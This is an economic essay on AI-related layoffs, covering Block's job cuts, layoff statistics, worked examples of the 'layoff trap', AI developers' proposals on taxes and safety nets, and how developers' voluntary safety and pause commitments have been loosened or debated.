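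Block is an AI adopter, a company that uses AI in its own work, and it chose how many people to keep. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to build, whom to sell it to and what to promise. Both kinds of company could hold back to protect demand, but an adopter would give up savings on wages and a developer would give up sales.

### Block's layoffs

Block cut staff even though its executives had just described one of the strongest financial years in the company's history, as Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026) notes. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, said on the earnings call that "most companies are late" in recognising what AI had changed, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*. He also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, in a passage that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote at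 the start of their paper on the layoff trap. Dorsey expected most other firms to lay off workers and preferred to make his own cuts before he was forced to, but he did not mention that all those workers would buy less.

Block earns money directly from consumer spending because it charges shops a fee on sales made through its Square terminals. Suppose the 4,000 workers earned $150,000 each, and each spent $60,000 a year less after losing the job. Other businesses would lose $240 million a year in sales. If 5 percent of those sales would have gone through Square at a 3 percent fee, Block would lose $360,000 a year in fees and save $600 million in wages, a loss of 6 cents for every $100 saved.

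Block gave departing staff 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, which delayed the fall in their spending. AI may not be the only reason for the job cuts, since the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

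Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
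|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly figures vary so much that a few large announcements probably account for most of them. The total for the year so far is 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, although employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts overall.

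The companies that blamed AI for layoffs in November included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble plans by 2030 to cut 20 to 30 percent of the workforce that makes and ships its products. It sells washing powder and nappies to ordinary households almost everywhere, so it has about as much interest in other firms' payrolls as any company could. But the cuts save it the wages of its own workers, who buy only a tiny part of what it sells.

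Counting layoffs by employers' stated reasons can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, says AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives want anyway. But the count leaves out jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said in April that even where AI was not replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

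Job losses attributed to AI are small compared with total layoffs. In 2026, employers blamed AI for about 13,000 job cuts a month, while American firms were laying off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, net of the jobs it created there.

### Why the layoff wave has not come

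Goldman Sachs's economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that 2026 began with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but layoffs stayed historically low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they expect another year of little hiring and little firing before AI has a larger effect. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's Sarah Dong still sees the effect becoming "increasingly visible", chiefly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

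The small number of layoffs could be a sign of restraint, but a simpler explanation is that the work may be harder to automate than Dorsey thinks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares a job to a sandwich in which the filling shrinks while the bread, meaning checking and supervision, grows. Wilkins cites a workplace survey by the analytics company ActivTrak in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not.

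Firms have also cut back on hiring, which lowers their payrolls without dismissals. This does not protect demand, because people who would otherwise have been hired have less to spend, just as people who lose their jobs do.

Managers also have personal reasons to keep employees. The writer Richard Hanania listed eight in November, including having somebody to boss around, having somebody to share the blame, and not feeling like a bad guy. The managers Bewley interviewed in the 1990s had similar worries about morale. Hanania's list does not include protecting other firms' sales.

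No large company appears to have said that it limited AI layoffs to protect demand. Companies that have publicly held back or reversed course have given reasons specific to their own business. The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring and said that its AI assistant did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents. It started recruiting people again in 2025 because the service had got worse. IBM said early in 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, partly so that it would have experienced staff later.

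Layoffs blamed on AI have so far taken little demand away from firms as a group. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026. If all of those workers had earned $100,000 a year and none had found other work, their lost pay would total about $21 billion a year. American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, an increase 33 times as large as the lost pay. In Kalecki's equation, investment raises firms' combined profits, though the part spent on imported chips raises profits abroad. Construction linked to data centres has also added an estimated 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022.

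That support could disappear quickly. Construction jobs end when the building is finished, and in November American payrolls fell by 6,000. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, and finds that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more in slowdowns. Employment of clerks, secretaries and machine operators fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. If AI follows the same path, firms adopting it will have to choose between cutting jobs and protecting demand during a slump, when they have the least money to spare and the lost spending does the most harm.

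### What developers say about jobs

AI developers talk about job losses far more openly than the firms that might cause them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that half of all junior office jobs might disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. By May 2026 he was also arguing, more hopefully, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10 percent.

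"We are not seeking job displacement," Anthropic wrote in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), adding that it was working to prevent or minimise it. The framework treats sharing the gains widely, rather than stimulating growth, as the main problem. This assumes that somebody will buy what the more productive economy makes. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, by contrast, automation can lower output because workers have less to spend. Anthropic's remedies would help in that case too, since displaced workers could spend the money they were given, but the company recommends them for reasons of fairness and security.

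Its proposals depend on how bad unemployment gets. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises them as investment accounts and wage insurance now, more generous unemployment benefits if unemployment reaches recession levels, and payments resembling a basic income if it rises higher than ever before. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take one that pays less. For a worker who drops from $80,000 to $60,000, insurance that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year.

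Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes close to asking adopters to hold back in one proposal. It says governments should consider giving firms incentives to displace workers gradually if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. A firm could refuse the incentive, so this would count as urging. Slower displacement would give people more time to find other work, which is one of the few things that shrink the loss in the layoff trap.

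OpenAI published its own proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. They include a public wealth fund that would pay all citizens, safety nets that expand automatically, a four-day week and what commentators called a robot tax, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the document a starting point. OpenAI also asks for faster building of the electricity grid, which it needs for its data centres, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was considering who should receive grants, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

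The four-day week raises the same question as in the 1930s, whether employers or workers pay for shorter hours. If weekly pay stayed the same, each hour of work would cost the employer 25 percent more.

On 13 July 2026 Stanford University's digital economy lab published an open letter in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, said that institutions "must act now" on AI's effect on the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, but does not name them. In the four-sentence letter, the signatories list large-scale job displacement as a risk and ask leaders to build incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Signing the letter did not commit any company to change what it builds, sells or charges.

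### Who would pay

Anthropic announced in June that it would spend an initial $200 million on research into AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The headline of *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes the accompanying policy proposals as a tax on the company to pay for the jobs its AI destroys. Amodei wants the government to promise economic support to people who lose out, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

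The $200 million is a small part of Anthropic's income. The company said in April that its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, and at that rate it takes in $200 million in about two and a half days. By comparison, Henry Ford expected his five-dollar day to cost $10 million in its first year, about 11 percent of his company's 1913 sales. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That is a much larger sacrifice, but it comes from their personal wealth and does not change the company's products or prices.

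Most of the money in these plans would come from taxes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that fast growth would raise enough extra tax revenue to help displaced workers on a scale unimaginable today, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). That works only if the growth arrives. In a slump caused by weak demand, people would need more help but there would be less tax revenue to fund it, so a government would have to borrow first.

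OpenAI's robot tax would fall on companies that cut costs by replacing people with automated systems, according to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Those companies are OpenAI's customers, but the tax could still hurt a developer because its customers would buy less AI.

Amodei suggested a different kind of tax in a 2025 interview with the news site Axios. Each time somebody used an AI company's models, the company would pay perhaps 3 percent of what it earned to the government, which would redistribute the money. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. Brookings lists a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text developers count to measure use, among the ideas now being discussed.

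The worked example of the layoff trap can be used to estimate how much such a tax could do if the developer adds all of it to its price. In that example, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and seven firms each automate 65 percent of their tasks, though 35 percent would be best for them as a group.

| Tax on the price of AI | Tasks each firm automates | Share of workers' lost pay the tax could replace |
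|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0% |
| 3% | 64.1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 35% | 43% |

In this example, a 3 percent tax would replace little of the lost pay and prevent hardly any layoffs. The tax would have to double the price of AI to bring automation down to the level that is best for the seven firms. If the developer absorbed the 3 percent tax instead of raising its price, its customers would automate as much as before.

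### Selling automation

AI developers look better placed than most employers to hold back together, because there are few of them. Perhaps half a dozen companies build the most capable models, compared with the 55 utilities that agreed to inspect one another's reactors. Each developer can also try its rivals' products on the day they are released.

But developers don't feel the demand effect just because there are few of them. In the layoff trap, when there are few firms, each holds back because it loses a large share of the sales its own layoffs destroy. A developer sells to the firms that lay workers off, and the lost sales fall on those firms and everyone else the workers used to buy from.

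In the same example, one developer supplying all seven firms receives revenue of 0.195 for each worker the firms started with if they automate 65 percent of their tasks, and 0.105 if they stop at 35 percent. Stopping at 35 percent therefore cuts the developer's revenue by 0.09 per worker, or nearly half, and raises each customer's profit by 0.045 per worker. The customers could afford to compensate the developer only if at least half of its price went on running costs that it would save.

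Even if nobody held back, the developer would not lose income until its customers began to close, because each firm in the model automates the same fraction of its tasks no matter how far its own sales fall.

Developers sell subscriptions to households, and a laid-off worker may cancel one. At $20 a month, the developer would lose $240 a year. If AI does a $60,000 job for 30 percent of the wage, the former employer pays $18,000 a year for it, 75 times the lost subscription revenue.

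A developer without rivals would slow automation by charging more. In the example, a single supplier would earn the most revenue at a price of 0.475 per task, and each firm would then automate 47.5 percent of its tasks. Competition between developers pushes prices down, and the price of a model of any given ability has fallen steeply from year to year. If developers agreed to stop cutting prices, they would be forming a price-fixing cartel, regardless of its effect on jobs.

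AI developers also have large investments to recover. Goldman Sachs estimates companies' AI-related capital spending worldwide at more than $1 trillion in 2026. Wages are most businesses' largest cost, so replacing workers is an obvious way for customers to justify large AI bills.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described one choice that developers could make within these limits, which is to encourage customers to use AI to do more with the same number of people rather than the same work with fewer. He wanted Anthropic to steer companies this way where it could. But he expected the market to produce both uses, and thought that any AI company that wanted to remain competitive would have to serve some of each. One developer can do little to change this, since a customer it turned away could buy much the same thing from a rival.

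### Promises to pause

A developer would bear more of the harm from a safety disaster than from the demand lost when AI replaces workers. If criminals used a company's model to attack a hospital or build a weapon, the company could face lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers. Its rivals would suffer too, as other nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. Developers therefore have a stronger private reason to hold back to prevent disasters than to protect jobs, and several have promised to hold back for safety.

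In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic never announced a pause, but the policy had some effect. In May 2025, for example, the company added stricter protections against weapons misuse to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

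On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 29-month-old commitment to pause regardless of what others did. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, that governments had been slow to make rules, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards by itself. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. It would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

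The argument about careless rivals may well be right, and it is stronger than the equivalent argument about layoffs. A developer that stops could lose its influence over the technology to a less careful rival, while an employer that keeps its staff does not make its competitors' layoffs worse. But any developer, including a careless one, can sincerely make the same argument. The condition about leading the race is also hard to check, because a company can always judge that a rival is close behind.

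Other developers had put conditions on their promises from the start or added them later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its protections stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would do much less good if the rest of the field did not adopt similar ones.

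These clauses resemble the 1929 promise to President Hoover, which left each employer free to follow a rival's wage cut. If each developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the whole group's safeguards depend on its least careful member. OpenAI's extra conditions would slow this loosening, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. The law makes it harder for companies to break their promises quietly, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

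Anthropic gave up government business three days after it changed its policy. The Defense Department had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, acting alone, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, though it had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

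In April Anthropic also kept a profitable product, Claude Mythos Preview, off the general market. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software, according to Anthropic's policy page. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also avoided the embarrassment of having its product used to break into computers on a large scale. A developer faces no comparable embarrassment when its customers lay people off.

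### The Paris Call and the case against Anthropic

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

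Sharing alerts costs a developer little and protects it from attacks that have already hit a rival, so this part of the Call may work the way Responsible Care did in reducing chemical accidents. The promise about testing is weaker because each company can decide when a test is appropriate.

Nine days later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that it dropped the commitment to pause in February. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

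The people who signed the statement probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Someone who wants faster progress may object to its warnings, while a safety researcher may object to its racing. The statement came shortly before the company's planned public share sale, when bad publicity could cost it money. Rivals that had promised less did not attract such a statement, so a company can suffer more for breaking a strict promise than for never making one. Similarly, the textile mills that had not been at Hoover's meeting drew much less attention than U.S. Steel when they cut wages.

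Before the statement appeared, Anthropic had defended its position by arguing that voluntary restraint cannot be relied on this heavily. Its offer to pause depends on its rivals doing the same, and it writes that only governments can set rules for the whole industry with the force of law. In its safety proposals, Anthropic asks for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which would bind both it and its competitors. But to slow layoffs, it asks governments only to consider incentives.
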